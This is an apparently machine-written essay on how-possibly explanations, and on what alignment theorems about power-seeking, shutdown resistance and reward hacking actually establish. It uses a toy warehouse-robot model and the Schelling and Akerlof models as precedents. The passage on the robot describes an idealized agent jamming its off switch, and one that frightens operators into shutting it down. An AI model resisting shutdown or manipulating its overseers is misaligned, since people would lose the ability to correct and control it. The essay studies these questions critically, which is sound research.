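# How-Possibly Models and Existence Proofs in AI Alignment Theory: Judging What They Establish

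## How-possibly models and the alignment results that resemble them

A how-possibly explanation is an account of how something could happen, whether or not it did happen that way. Philosophers have debated such accounts since the 1950s, first in historical writing and later in simplified models from biology and economics. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, has many results of a similar form. A researcher defines an artificial agent mathematically and proves that it would gather more power than its task needs, block its own off switch, or interfere with the signal that scores its work.

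Suppose a theorem correctly proves that a certain kind of agent resists shutdown under stated conditions. The theorem can refute a general belief about machines, such as the belief that nothing with a harmless goal would resist shutdown, even if no real system is the agent it describes. But it doesn't prove that the systems companies train and sell are dangerous, because its conclusion holds only under the stated conditions.

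### Models and their targets

A model is a simplified stand-in that people study to learn about a system or class of systems, called its target. In alignment, the target might be one company's chatbots, every system that learns from rewards, or machines that nobody has built yet, and papers do not always specify which. An idealization is an assumption that the modeler knows to be false of the target but makes for simplicity, for instance that the agent foresees the result of every action. A theorem is a statement proved from assumptions, and the proof makes certain only that the conclusion follows from them.

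Physicists have long used very simple models, which they call toy models. According to *Emergence* (2025), a work on how complex behavior arises across the sciences, people usually introduce a toy model to answer basic questions about what is possible, and it need not correspond to any real system. Good toy models have also turned out more useful than their inventors expected. This is some encouragement, but it applies only to good toy models, and nobody can tell which ones are good when they are first published.

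Many idealizations could not be true of anything, which makes it hard to see how models that rely on them can teach us about possibilities. No physical machine calculates without error or delay, so a theorem about an error-free, instantaneous machine seems to describe something impossible. Verreault-Julien, in *Understanding With Models*, replies that the possibility claim is a separate claim about the world, not about the model's assumptions. The model is evidence for that claim, and whoever makes it must give a reason to think the evidence carries over to the world. Verreault-Julien allows that such evidence may weaken as the assumptions move further from what is possible.

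### Dray and the catch at the fence

The term "how-possibly" comes from the philosophy of history. In *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, William Dray (1957) argued against the covering-law account of explanation, on which a historian explains an event by deriving it from general laws and the circumstances, showing that it had to happen. His counterexample was a radio broadcast of a baseball game. The announcer says that a long fly ball is about to hit high up on the fence, then that the centre fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high cannot see how he could have reached it. The fielder had run up the ladder of a scorekeeper's platform at the back of centre field.

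Hearing about the ladder resolves the listeners' puzzle because it removes their presumption that the catch could not have happened. It does not tell them what drove the fielder to such an effort or teach them a law about fielders. It also does not show that the catch was inevitable, since a player at the top of a ladder can drop the ball. Dray called this kind of explanation how-possibly and contrasted it with why-necessarily explanation, which removes the presumption that the event need not have happened. Later writers more often contrast how-possibly explanations with how-actually explanations, which describe how something did in fact come about.

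The ladder fully answers the question of how the catch was possible, even though it didn't guarantee the catch. A how-possibly explanation can look like an unfinished how-actually explanation, because a full explanation would list enough conditions to guarantee the event. Dray anticipated this objection in 1957 and conceded that someone who has learned how an event was possible can sensibly go on to ask why it had to happen, while it makes no sense to ask how it was possible after learning why it had to happen. But a listener who asks for the remaining conditions is asking a different question.

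Carl Hempel, the leading defender of covering laws, was not persuaded. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), he argued that how-possibly questions depend entirely on what the questioner happens to believe. In one example, a friend reports that a teaspoon melted in a cup of hot punch. It might be enough to point out that some metals, such as Wood's alloy, melt at that temperature. A full explanation would go on to establish that this spoon was a practical joker's spoon made of the alloy, so here the how-possibly explanation looks like the first part of a full one. In a footnote, Hempel gave a different kind of case. Someone who believes that spilling salt always brings bad luck within three days spills some, and is puzzled to be fine on day four. One can tell this person that the rule is false, but there is no further explanation of why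 the bad luck did not come.

Many alignment theorems are similar to the salt case. They give a counterexample to a general rule that people found plausible, and there is no fuller story to tell about a particular event, because there was no event.

The "incomplete" view became the usual one among philosophers of biology. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, traces this to Robert Brandon. In 1990, Brandon listed five kinds of evidence that an ideal explanation of an adaptation would have, including evidence that selection took place and information about the trait's genetics. An account with only some of the five explains how the trait possibly arose. The next year, David Resnik wrote that how-possibly and how-actually explanations differ in degree, since evidence comes in degrees.

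Dray replied to his critics in 1968 and conceded little. His useful point, as Verreault-Julien reports it, is that a how-possibly explanation can itself be unconfirmed. An explanation's degree of confirmation is therefore separate from the question it answers. For example, a listener might only guess that there was a ladder. Evidence could confirm the guess, but no amount of evidence about the ladder would show that the catch had to happen.

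Alignment theorems also differ from Dray's cases. The ladder and the catch were both real, but a theorem about shutdown may concern behavior that nobody has seen, and its "ladder" is an assumption. By Dray's strict standard, it would be at best a possible how-possibly explanation. A looser definition fits better, such as the one in Verreault-Julien (2018), *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* There, a how-actually explanation has the form "p because q", and a how-possibly explanation has the form "it is possible that p because q", where the sense of "possible" still needs to be specified. In the shutdown case, p is "the agent resists shutdown" and q is "it competently pursues an ordinary goal". The doubt was about whether q could bring about p, not about p on its own, since machines with broken switches fail to stop all the time.

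A model's causal claim needs checking even when its other claims are correct. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, argues that a toy model can represent the cause and the effect accurately and still give only a possible explanation. A trained system might pursue an ordinary goal and resist shutdown, as in the theorem, but resist for some other reason, such as having learned from stories in which robots behave that way.

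### Existence and prevalence

Someone opens a bicycle lock with the barrel of a ballpoint pen. If the manufacturer had advertised that nobody could open this lock without the key, that one lock refutes the advertisement. But a cyclist can learn almost nothing from it about how many locks of that brand a pen would open, and even less about how many stolen bicycles were taken that way. To find out, the cyclist would have to choose a population (all locks of the brand in one city, say), draw a sample and count.

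Opening the lock with a pen is an existence result because it shows that at least one case with a stated property exists. A prevalence claim is about how often a behavior occurs in a stated population of systems. People easily mistake the first for the second, because "this lock can be opened with a pen" sounds like a remark about the brand in general.

Opening the lock with a pen showed that at least one real lock on the street had the fault. An alignment theorem alone does not show that even one real system behaves like the agent it describes, because that agent is a mathematical object.

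In some fields, the gap between how-possibly and how-actually explanations hardly matters. Cuffaro (2014), in *How-Possibly Explanations in (Quantum) Computer Science*, argues that once someone has explained how a quantum computer can possibly outperform an ordinary one, asking how it actually does so adds little. That seems right when the subject is the algorithms themselves. But alignment researchers mostly want to know about trained systems, whose inner workings nobody wrote down, and most of the work there is finding out how those systems actually work.

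### A robot with three states

Many of the theorems use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. A small example has three states, called Asked, Running and Off. A warehouse robot starts in Asked, where a person has just told it to stop. It can choose "comply", which leads to Off, or "block", which jams its switch and leads to Running, where it carries on working. Off and Running each have only one action, which leads back to the same state, so the robot stays there.

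The circles are the states and the arrows are the actions. In larger examples, an action may lead to any of several states with different probabilities. The process is "Markov" because those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. This robot has a choice only in Asked, so it has two policies, complying and blocking, if we leave aside random choices.

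The reward function assigns a number to each step. Blocking gives a reward of −2, once, for the effort. Every later step in Running gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The discount rate, γ, which many papers call the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. The optimal policy is the one with the largest expected total after discounting.

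Complying earns 0. Blocking earns

−2 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = −2 + γ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 the total is −2 + 9 = 7, so the optimal policy is to block. With γ = 0.5 it is −2 + 1 = −1, so the robot complies. The optimal policy switches at γ = 2/3. The modeller did not give the robot a wish to survive, but did include a "block" action and set the reward for being off to zero.

Brainard (2020), in *How to Explain How-Possibly*, distinguishes demonstrating that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. The robot example does some of both, since readers can follow the arithmetic and see where the incentive comes from. A proof that only derived a contradiction from "every agent complies" would establish that a blocking agent exists without showing what one would be like.

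The same diagram shows the difference between "some", "most" and "all". With γ at 0.9, blocking is optimal for *some* reward function, namely the one above. It is not optimal for *all* reward functions. If the robot receives a reward of 0.9 for each step in Off, complying is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is more than the 7 from blocking. If that reward can be any number x from 0 to 1, blocking is optimal whenever 9x is less than 7. This holds for x below 7/9, about 78 percent of the range, so blocking is optimal for *most* of these reward functions.

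The 78 percent is a share of the numbers between 0 and 1, all weighted equally, but developers do not pick rewards at random from that range. The calculation involves no population of systems, so the figure is not a prevalence claim. The statement that blocking is optimal for *all* discount rates above 2/3 with the original rewards can also mislead. It is true without exception, but it concerns one robot with one set of payoffs.

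### Three families of results

Power-seeking results concern agents whose best policy is to keep many options open or to acquire things that help with almost any goal, such as money or computing power. Results on deference and shutdown concern agents that carry on when people try to stop or correct them. Some of these are impossibility theorems, which prove that a list of conditions cannot all hold together. Results on reward hacking concern agents that serve their designers badly while doing well on a proxy reward, which the designers use in place of what they really want. Results on reward tampering concern agents that interfere with the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task.

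Work on shutdown uses two similar terms, "shutdownable" and "corrigible." An agent is shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to. A corrigible agent accepts shutdown and correction and does not try to prevent or provoke them. An agent that always stops on request but hides its faults from the engineers who come to repair it is therefore shutdownable but not corrigible. The definition includes "provoke" because one way to stop the robot above from blocking the switch is to reward it more for a step in Off than for a step in Running, which would also give it a reason to frighten its operators into pressing the switch.

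Other theorems point the opposite way and prove that an agent of some kind would behave safely. They deserve the same treatment. A reader with a result from either side can put these questions to it, in this order:

1. What kind of possibility does the result claim: that the behavior involves no contradiction, that a machine could in principle show it, or that systems trained by present methods could?
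2. Which earlier claim does it refute, and did anyone hold that claim?
3. What ties the model to real systems, given the idealizations in it?
4. Did the modeler put the conclusion into the assumptions, for instance by the choice of actions or rewards?
5. What evidence would show how often the behavior occurs, and in which population of systems?

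## Two precedents with a known record: segregation and the market for lemons

Few alignment theorems are old enough for anyone to know how well they describe real systems. Two existence results in economics have a much longer record. George Akerlof argued in 1970 that a market can collapse because sellers know more than buyers, and Thomas Schelling argued in 1971 that people with mild preferences about their neighbors can end up in sharply separated neighborhoods. Clearly, neither model is a realistic description of a market or city, and researchers are still working out how often real markets collapse and real neighborhoods segregate for these reasons.

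### Schelling's checkerboard

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, placed two kinds of counters, stars and zeros, at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, and left about a third of the squares empty. A counter's neighbors are the counters on the eight squares around it. If fewer than half of them are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square where at least half would be. Each move changes the neighborhoods around both the old square and the new one, so counters that had enough neighbors of their own kind can end up with too few. The process stops when no counter has to move under this rule.

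At the start, 43 of the 138 counters were discontented, and on average about half of a counter's neighbors were of its own kind. On one finished board, that share averaged five-sixths for zeros and four-fifths for stars, and the number of counters with no neighbor of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. Schelling moved the counters by hand. When he moved the same counters in a different order, they separated even more, and about two-thirds had no neighbor of the other kind.

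In a small example, four A households and four B households alternate along a street of ten houses, with the two houses at the right-hand end empty. Each household wants at least one next-door neighbor, and wants at least half of its next-door neighbors to be of its own kind. The households take turns from left to right. A discontented household moves to the nearest empty house that meets both conditions, or stays put if there is none.

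```
A B A B A B A B . .   all eight households are discontented
A . A B A B A B B .   the first B moves to the ninth house
A A . B A B A B B .   the second A moves to the second house
A A . . A B A B B B   the second B moves to the tenth house
A A A . . B A B B B   the third A moves to the third house
A A A A . B . B B B   the fourth A moves to the fourth house
A A A A . . B B B B   the third B, on its second turn, moves to the seventh house
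```

Every household would have been content with one neighbor of each kind, and the order AABBAABB would have satisfied the whole street. The households still ended up completely separated, because each one looked only for a house that suited itself. The outcome also depended on the starting order, since nobody would have moved if the street had begun as AABBAABB.

The degree of segregation also depends on the share of like neighbors the rule requires for each counter. When Schelling set that share at about a third, the separation was slight, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbors for every unlike one. When he set it at half, the ratio was four to one or more. Other accounts make the model sound less sensitive to this requirement. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, ran a later version on a computer and confirmed a strong tendency toward sharp segregation even when the requirement is quite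 weak. Schelling warned in 1971 that he had run too few boards to generalize.

He also did not claim to have found the main cause of segregation in American cities. He left out organized discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, but said he did not mean that either was less powerful. He acknowledged that the process he studied might be only third in importance.

### Other preferences

Agents in Schelling's model are content when all their neighbors are of their own kind. In *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, Pancs and Vriend (2003) gave agents a preference for mixing. These agents most prefer a neighborhood split exactly in half, get less satisfaction as their own kind's majority grows, and get none from being in the minority. On a 5-by-5 board with ten agents of each kind, 98 percent of 1,000 runs ended in complete segregation, compared with 91 percent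 under Schelling's original preferences. This happens because the evenly mixed spots run out, and agents who can't get one would rather live among their own kind than in a minority.

The result on the board depends on that last preference. When Pancs and Vriend made agents dislike majorities and minorities equally, the small board stayed well short of complete segregation, and a 100-by-100 board ended up looking almost random. But they proved that the same agents segregate completely on a ring, where newcomers squeeze in between two neighbors instead of moving to a vacant square. In the 2003 abstract, they wrote that a strict preference for integration "will lead to segregation". In the journal version (Pancs and Vriend 2007), they changed "will" to "may".

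Bruch and Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, questioned a different assumption. Schelling's counters have a threshold, so a neighborhood with 25 percent of their own kind is as bad as one with 45 percent, and 55 percent is as good as 95. Bruch and Mare thought real people notice smaller differences. In a 1976 Detroit survey, 71 percent of white respondents said they would move into a neighborhood that was 7 percent black, half into one that was 21 percent black, 26 percent into one that was 36 percent black, and 16 percent into one that was 57 percent black. The share falls gradually, but it would also do so if each person had a sharp threshold and the thresholds differed.

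Bruch and Mare then simulated a city of 250,000 homes. They measured segregation with the index of dissimilarity, which is 0 when both groups are spread evenly and 1 when they are completely separate. Agents with thresholds produced high segregation, but when agents' liking for a neighborhood rose steadily with their own group's share, the index leveled off at about 0.1. Bruch and Mare concluded that high segregation occurs only when people have thresholds. The article won three sociology prizes, but its broader conclusion resulted from a programming error.

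Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy programmed the model twice, in different languages, and could not reproduce the result (*Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, 2007, a comment that appeared in print in 2009). They traced the disagreement to β, a parameter that sets how much weight agents give to a neighborhood's makeup relative to chance. At β = 0, agents move at random. Bruch and Mare had shown results for β = 1 and reported that higher values gave similar results. But β = 1 leaves a lot to chance. If half the vacancies are in neighborhoods that a threshold agent dislikes, it moves into one of them 27 percent of the time.

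A city with only two neighborhoods is enough to show why β matters. Let m be the white share of neighborhood 1, and let neighborhood 2 be its mirror image, with a white share of 1 − m. If liking rises steadily with own-group share, a white resident who is choosing a home picks neighborhood 1 with probability

e^(βm) / (e^(βm) + e^(β(1 − m))),

and this probability becomes the next value of m. Start at m = 0.9. With β = 1, m goes to 0.69, then 0.59, then 0.55, and on toward an even mix. With β = 3 it rises instead, and settles at about 0.93. The change comes at β = 2: up to that value an even mix is the only resting point, and above it the even mix is unstable.

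The large simulation behaved similarly. Agents with steadily rising preferences produced high segregation once β was above 3, and more than agents with thresholds once it was above 5. Bruch and Mare (2008) replied in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, where they reported an error in their code and wrote that their findings for the higher values of β "were wrong". They also accepted that preferences estimated from the Detroit survey are consistent with high segregation. The survey evidence, which had counted against Schelling's model, therefore now supported it, although a simulation based on survey answers still cannot show that Detroit became segregated in this way.

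The two teams still disagreed about people who want diversity. Van de Rijt and colleagues found that such people segregate too, if they respond to small differences and rarely make mistakes in choosing. This result disappears if agents care too little about which group fills a one-group neighborhood, much as it did in Pancs and Vriend's board model. Bruch and Mare replied that the result holds only under a narrow set of assumptions, and that the preference of black respondents in Detroit for mixed neighborhoods is consistent with very low segregation.

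### Looking for tipping in the census

Schelling's 1971 paper also contains a model in which everyone shares one neighborhood with fixed boundaries and cares about its overall makeup. Such a neighborhood can tip. Once the minority share passes a certain point, some white residents leave, which lowers the white share and gives others a reason to leave. Most of the economists who used census data tested this model rather than the checkerboard.

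Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, studied census tracts, which are areas of about 4,000 people, in just over 100 metropolitan areas between 1970 and 2000. For each city and decade, they used two-thirds of the tracts to find the tipping point, the minority share at which white population growth seemed to drop. They measured the drop in the remaining third, so that a chance pattern in the tracts used to find the point could not also produce the measured drop. White growth, as a percentage of a tract's initial population, was 12 points lower just past the tipping point in the 1970s, 14 points lower in the 1980s and 7 points lower in the 1990s. Tipping points mostly fell between 5 and 20 percent minority, and they were higher in cities with more tolerant white residents. Pittsburgh in the 1980s showed no sudden drop.

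Using the same data, Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, concluded that the tipping model "largely fails the tests". He estimated how the white share changes across the whole range, from neighborhoods with no white residents to all-white ones, rather than looking for a jump at one point. The model predicts that mostly white neighborhoods above the tipping point stay that way while mixed ones lose their white residents, but he found more white flight from neighborhoods that started with a high white share than from mixed ones. He argues that a local jump is necessary but not sufficient for the tipping story.

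In *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, Davis, Easton and Thies (2025) sorted the tracts by location, repeated the test of Card and colleagues, and found that the size of the jump depended on where a tract was. In the suburbs, much of the apparent tipping came from white families moving into remote areas rather than leaving mixed ones. In city tracts far from existing minority areas, the effect was statistically zero in the first two decades and small in the third. In city tracts close to those areas, it averaged only about 5 percent, even though drastic white departures were concentrated there.

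Schelling's checkerboard model did better. Davis and colleagues found that racial change happened mostly along the edges of existing clusters, as one would expect if people care who lives in the next tract as well as in their own. This is good evidence for one ingredient of the model, but much weaker evidence that mild preferences were enough to cause segregation, because strong preferences would also produce clusters with moving edges.

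How American segregation began is a separate question, and individual moves seem to have played a part. Shertzer and Walsh (2016), as reported by Kollmann, Marsiglio and Suardi (2018), found that white flight could explain between 34 and 50 percent of the rise in segregation between 1910 and 1930. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook entry, therefore probably goes too far in claiming that the model, though beautiful, has "absolutely nothing to do with" how segregation began. But at least half of the rise had other causes, and the estimate does not show that the people who left had only mild preferences.

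### Akerlof's used cars

"Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. In Akerlof's example, from *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), cars differ only in quality, which is measured in money and is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality q is worth q to its owner and 1.5q to a buyer, so nearly every car could be sold at a price that leaves both sides better off. But buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale, while each owner knows the quality of their own car.

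Suppose the price p is at most 2. Owners offer a car only if its quality is at or below p, so the cars on sale range evenly in quality from 0 to p, with an average of p/2. Buyers will pay 1.5 times that, or 3p/4, which is less than the price, so no trade takes place. At a price of 1.20, for example, the average quality is 0.60 and buyers will pay 0.90. If the price drops to 0.90, owners withdraw the cars of quality above 0.90, and buyers will pay only 0.675. At a price above 2, owners offer every car, but the average quality is 1 and buyers will pay no more than 1.50, so no trade takes place at those prices either.

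If the owners knew as little as the buyers, they would value an unknown car at 1 and the buyers would value it at 1.50, so all the cars could sell at a price in between. The owners' extra knowledge therefore stops the trade.

The complete collapse also depends on the numbers. Suppose inspections take the worst cars off the road, so that quality ranges from 0.5 to 2. At price p, the average quality of the cars on offer is (0.5 + p)/2. Buyers will pay 3(0.5 + p)/4, which is at least p as long as p is no more than 1.5. At a price of 1.5, two-thirds of the cars sell and the owners of the best third keep theirs. If the worst car has a quality of 1, every car can sell at a price of 2. Sellers know more than buyers in all three versions, but the harm ranges from total collapse to no lost sales.

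People do buy used cars, so the version of the model with no trade does not describe that market accurately. Akerlof wanted to explain why nearly new cars sell for so much less than new ones, and a version in which only some of the good cars leave the market fits that better. But as Sugden points out, Akerlof gave no evidence that owners of nearly new cars know much more about them than buyers do. Akerlof did give brief examples from other markets, including insurance and credit, and described guarantees and brand names as responses to the problem in real markets.

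### Trucks, drivers and annuities

Eric Bond tested the idea on pickup trucks in *A Direct Test of the "Lemons" Model* (1982). If owners tend to keep good trucks and sell bad ones, trucks bought used should need more repairs than trucks of similar age and mileage still with their first owners. Bond compared the two groups in American survey data and found no significant difference in major repairs.

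In car insurance, the buyer may know more than the seller about the risk of a crash. If drivers act on that knowledge, those who buy more cover should have more accidents than other drivers who look the same to the insurer. Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié looked for this pattern among inexperienced French drivers in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (2000) and did not find it.

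Amy Finkelstein and James Poterba did find signs of private knowledge in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (2004), a study of British annuities. An annuity pays its owner an income for life, so customers who live longer cost the company more. Customers who chose payments that rise over time tended to live longer than others, and those who chose a guarantee that could pay their heirs tended to die sooner. The size of the annuity made no substantial difference to how long customers lived, so a study of annuity size alone would have missed the effect.

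Neither null result shows that Akerlof's reasoning was wrong. Truck buyers may inspect what they buy, new drivers may not know how risky they are, and cautious people may both buy more insurance and crash less, which would hide the pattern. But nobody could have predicted from Akerlof's algebra that the effect would appear in annuities and not in pickup trucks, or from Schelling's board that Pittsburgh would have no sudden drop. The models gave researchers an idea of what to measure, such as repairs at a given mileage or white departures at a given minority share. A theorem about shutdown can also help alignment researchers decide what to measure.

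## Naming the kind of possibility a result claims

Someone who has worked through the three-state warehouse robot example might conclude that an agent could disable its off switch. The example's arithmetic is exact, but this conclusion is ambiguous because "could" has more than one meaning. It may mean that nobody knows enough to rule the behavior out, or that some machine is capable of it, regardless of what anybody knows. Evidence for one claim can provide no support for the other.

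### Any population, or this one

Patrick Forber, a philosopher of biology, distinguished two kinds of how-possibly explanation in *Confirmation and Explaining How Possible* (2010). A global explanation shows that some process could produce a certain kind of evolutionary change in an idealized population. A local explanation shows that a known process could have produced something biologists observed in a real population, given what they know about that population. Explaining why it did happen requires a how-actually explanation.

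If a slightly harmful gene has spread to every bird on an island, luck is one possible explanation. A biologist can prove that luck alone will sometimes cause this in a small model population. In a model flock of twelve, where each bird carries two copies of every gene, a new mutation starts as one copy in 24. If it had no effect on survival, it would have a 1 in 24 chance of eventually replacing the other 23 copies. A slightly harmful mutation has a somewhat lower chance. This explanation is global because it describes only the model population. It becomes local if records from the island show that a storm once left only a dozen birds alive. If the flock has always numbered in the millions, the proof is still valid, but luck is not a plausible explanation for what happened on the island.

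Most alignment theorems are global, with a variable in place of a real system's training history. A local explanation might start from a particular incident, such as a robot that kept working after a stop command, and use the robot's logs to show how its reward could have led to that behavior.

According to Forber, a global explanation needs no data about real populations, because it only has to show that an outcome is consistent with a specific set of information. Pearson points out that such an explanation is complete for its purpose. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss a theorem for lacking data about real systems if its author made only a global claim. An author who uses the same theorem to explain what a particular robot did does need such data.

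Forber's categories don't cover everything. Verreault-Julien cites George Ainslie's model of self-control, in which people who overvalue immediate rewards are still only moderately impulsive because they treat each choice as evidence of how they will choose later. The model is more than a study of what the mathematics allows, but it doesn't describe a particular group of people or rely on a known process. Experiments in which researchers train a small system to misbehave also fall between the categories, because the system is real but used only for the experiment.

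### Not ruled out, or able to happen

Till Grüne-Yanoff drew a different distinction in two 2021 papers, one with Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and one with Verreault-Julien. An explanation is epistemically possible if what we know about the actual world does not rule it out. It is objectively possible if things could have happened that way, whether or not they did.

Their example of an epistemic possibility is Paul Krugman's work on trade. Economists had long explained trade by differences between countries, but by the 1970s much of it was between rich countries that made similar things. Krugman showed in 1979 that even identical countries can gain from trade if long production runs are cheaper per unit. In a simplified version, two countries each have 40 workers and want both cars and tractors. A factory of either kind needs 10 workers to run at all, plus one for every vehicle. On its own, each country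 can make 10 cars and 10 tractors. If one country makes only cars and the other only tractors, they make 30 of each, and each country can have 15 cars and 15 tractors.

Economists could not rule out that savings from long production runs explained why France and Germany sold each other cars, so they had a reason to investigate. If they had found that long runs save nothing, the explanation would no longer have been epistemically possible.

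A simulation by Robert Axelrod and colleagues illustrates objective possibility. Its players meet the same partners repeatedly, and each can gain in the short run by cheating. Earlier simulations had placed such players on a grid, where cooperators can survive by clustering together. Axelrod and colleagues linked the players at random, which left almost no clusters, but kept the links fixed, and cooperation still survived. The result supports the claim that lasting links can sustain cooperation, which would be true even if every real village cooperated for some other reason.

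Epistemic possibility depends on what the speaker knows at the time. In early 2021, some people developed unusual blood clots after receiving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. In *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, Verreault-Julien (2023) quotes a hematologist who said the cause might be the vector (the modified virus that delivers the vaccine), an additive or the production process, and that she didn't know which. Later research pointed to the vector. Someone with no medical training could have ruled out fewer causes, and so would have had more epistemic possibilities. Verreault-Julien finds this awkward, since ignorance should not make anyone's explanations more valuable.

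Similarly, a visitor to the warehouse can truthfully say that, for all they know, the robot could jam its off switch, but an engineer who knows that the switch cuts the power from another building cannot. The visitor's claim reflects only what the visitor knows, so it is no reason to worry about the robot.

An explanation can also remain objectively possible even when there is evidence against it. Verreault-Julien thinks Schelling's model is an example. On this view, mild preferences can segregate a city, but it is doubtful that we can still say that, for all we know, they segregated real cities.

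### Logical, physical and trainable

Objective possibility comes in several strengths. Williamson, in *Modal Science*, counts physical possibility and immediate practical possibility among its types. Weber, in *Modeling the Biologically Possible*, notes that everything biologically possible is also physically possible, but not the other way round. For AI, it is useful to rank three kinds from least to most demanding. Logical possibility requires only that a description contain no contradiction. Physical possibility also requires that the laws of nature allow the thing described. The most demanding kind requires that people can achieve it with current training methods.

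Verreault-Julien illustrates the difference between logical and physical possibility with two solid balls, each more than a kilometer across. A uranium ball that size involves no contradiction, but it is physically impossible because the uranium would start a chain reaction before the ball got that big. A gold ball is physically possible, but nobody could make one today because all the gold ever mined would fit in a cube about 22 meters wide.

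Neural networks have a similar gap between what they can represent and what they will learn. Mathematicians have proved that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. If a policy of blocking the switch is such a function, some network can approximate it. But Verreault-Julien notes that these theorems don't show whether a given network will be able to learn the function.

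A proof that a system is logically possible does not show that training can produce it. But if a proof shows that a list of conditions is contradictory, no training method will produce a system that meets them all.

Current methods may be able to produce something that could not easily happen. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri (2018), in *Knowledge of objective modality*, ask whether Hillary Clinton could easily have won the 2016 presidential election, and how anyone could know, given that she lost. A team that spends months deliberately building a switch-blocking robot shows that current methods can produce one, but not that another team could easily get one by accident.

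The table gives four readings of "an agent could disable its off switch" and the support that the three-state robot provides for each.

| What the sentence means | Support from the three-state robot |
|---|---|
| An agent that does this involves no contradiction. | Full support, because the model describes such an agent. |
| The laws of nature allow a machine that does this. | Good support, with a little common knowledge. A laptop can solve the three-state problem and send the answer to a robot arm. |
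| Current methods could train a commercial warehouse robot that does this. | None on its own. The model contains no training and no commercial robot. |
| For all we know, the robot in this warehouse would do this. | None needed. The claim is true until somebody learns enough to rule it out. |

A claim about training has to specify the kind of system being trained. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, would soon teach a small program to block the switch in the three-state world if the discount rate is high enough. So current methods can certainly train an agent to disable its off switch, but that agent is a few lines of code and its switch is simulated. The claim about commercial robots may well be true, but the model is not the evidence for it. To support that claim, someone would have to train such robots or study how they learn.

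### Explaining how

A reader can accept that something is possible and still be unable to imagine how it might come about. Brainard argues in *How to Explain How-Possibly* that a how-possibly explanation must relieve this "imaginative frustration" by enabling the reader to picture it.

The three-state model would probably help a reader who has trouble imagining a robot that resists shutdown, but a bare proof by contradiction would not. On Brainard's account, the model explains nothing to a reader who never had that trouble. The possibility claim is equally true for both readers, so a result can be correct and important without explaining much. A vivid example can also seem like stronger evidence than it is.

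Johannes Persson's *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* (2011) shows that people use "explaining how possibly" for at least three different things. The first is removing an apparent conflict between an event and what someone believed beforehand. The second is offering a candidate explanation, usually with more candidates to follow. The third is giving part of the actual explanation, by establishing that some mechanism could produce the event and did, while leaving the details for later. Readers can easily miss that the third includes a claim about what happened. If a developer writes that a robot's reward led it to jam its switch, with details to follow, readers should ask for evidence from that robot, even if the report's title contains "how possibly".

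### Does anything go?

A critic could say that how-possibly explanations are no better than Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, in which the camel gets its hump because it keeps answering "Humph!" to everyone who asks it to work. Kipling's story has the form of an explanation, and if an explanation only has to be possible, any story may seem to qualify.

Verreault-Julien replies that "it is possible that p because q" is either true or false. For it to be true, p and q must both be possible, in the same sense of "possible". Young-earth creationists, for example, say a flood carved the Grand Canyon. Since their flood could not have done it, the claim that it possibly did is false too.

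Some how-possibly explanations have also been through tests they could have failed. In an example from Verreault-Julien, John Fennell and colleagues studied which colors are hardest to see in a forest or a desert. They timed people searching for colored targets, and processed some of the images to imitate the vision of animals that cannot tell red from green. A neural network trained on the results then predicted the times for all 16.8 million colors in a standard digital range. The researchers tested 25 of these colors with more people, and the results were consistent with the predictions. They suggested that tigers may be orange because their prey see orange as green. This is still only a possible explanation, and the tests used people instead of deer. But if the orange targets had been easy to find in the processed images, that would have counted against the explanation.

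A critic could object that almost any story that does not contradict itself is true in some imaginable world. Verreault-Julien responds that a possibility claim can be true and still irrelevant, and that scientists are usually interested in a narrower range of possibilities, such as those close to the actual world. This seems right, but closeness is a matter of degree, and Verreault-Julien offers no general test for separating just-so stories from serious explanations.

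The objection therefore succeeds against the weakest claims. Almost anything is possible if "possible" means only "free of contradiction", and a badly informed speaker can correctly say that a great many things are possible for all they know. The objection is much less convincing against a claim about what current methods could train, because such a claim can easily be false.

### Rewriting a theorem's summary

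A reader can turn the informal summary of a theorem into an explicit possibility claim in five steps:

1. Write it as "it is possible that p because q", and take q from the theorem's assumptions, not from the introduction to the paper.
2. Decide whether the claim is about what people know or about what could happen. If it is about knowledge, say whose knowledge, and at what date.
3. If it is about what could happen, replace "possible" with "logically possible", "physically possible" or "achievable with current training methods".
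4. Name the system or class of systems, and say whether it is real or idealized.
5. List what has to be true besides the theorem. If nobody has given evidence for an item on the list, go back to a weaker claim that doesn't need it.

For the warehouse robot, "an agent could disable its off switch" becomes "it is logically possible that an idealized agent blocks its off switch because it maximizes discounted reward, when blocking gives a one-time reward of -2, each later step of running gives 1, being off gives 0, and the discount factor is above 2/3." To make the same claim about a commercial robot trained with current methods, one would need evidence that such a robot can reach its switch and that its training would lead it to value future rewards in this way.

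## Finding the claim that an existence result refutes

A proof that some idealized agent could block its off switch should change the mind of someone who thought no such agent was possible, but someone who already assumed one was possible learns little from it. To judge how much a result matters, a reader therefore has to find out what people believed before it appeared.

### Learning without resemblance

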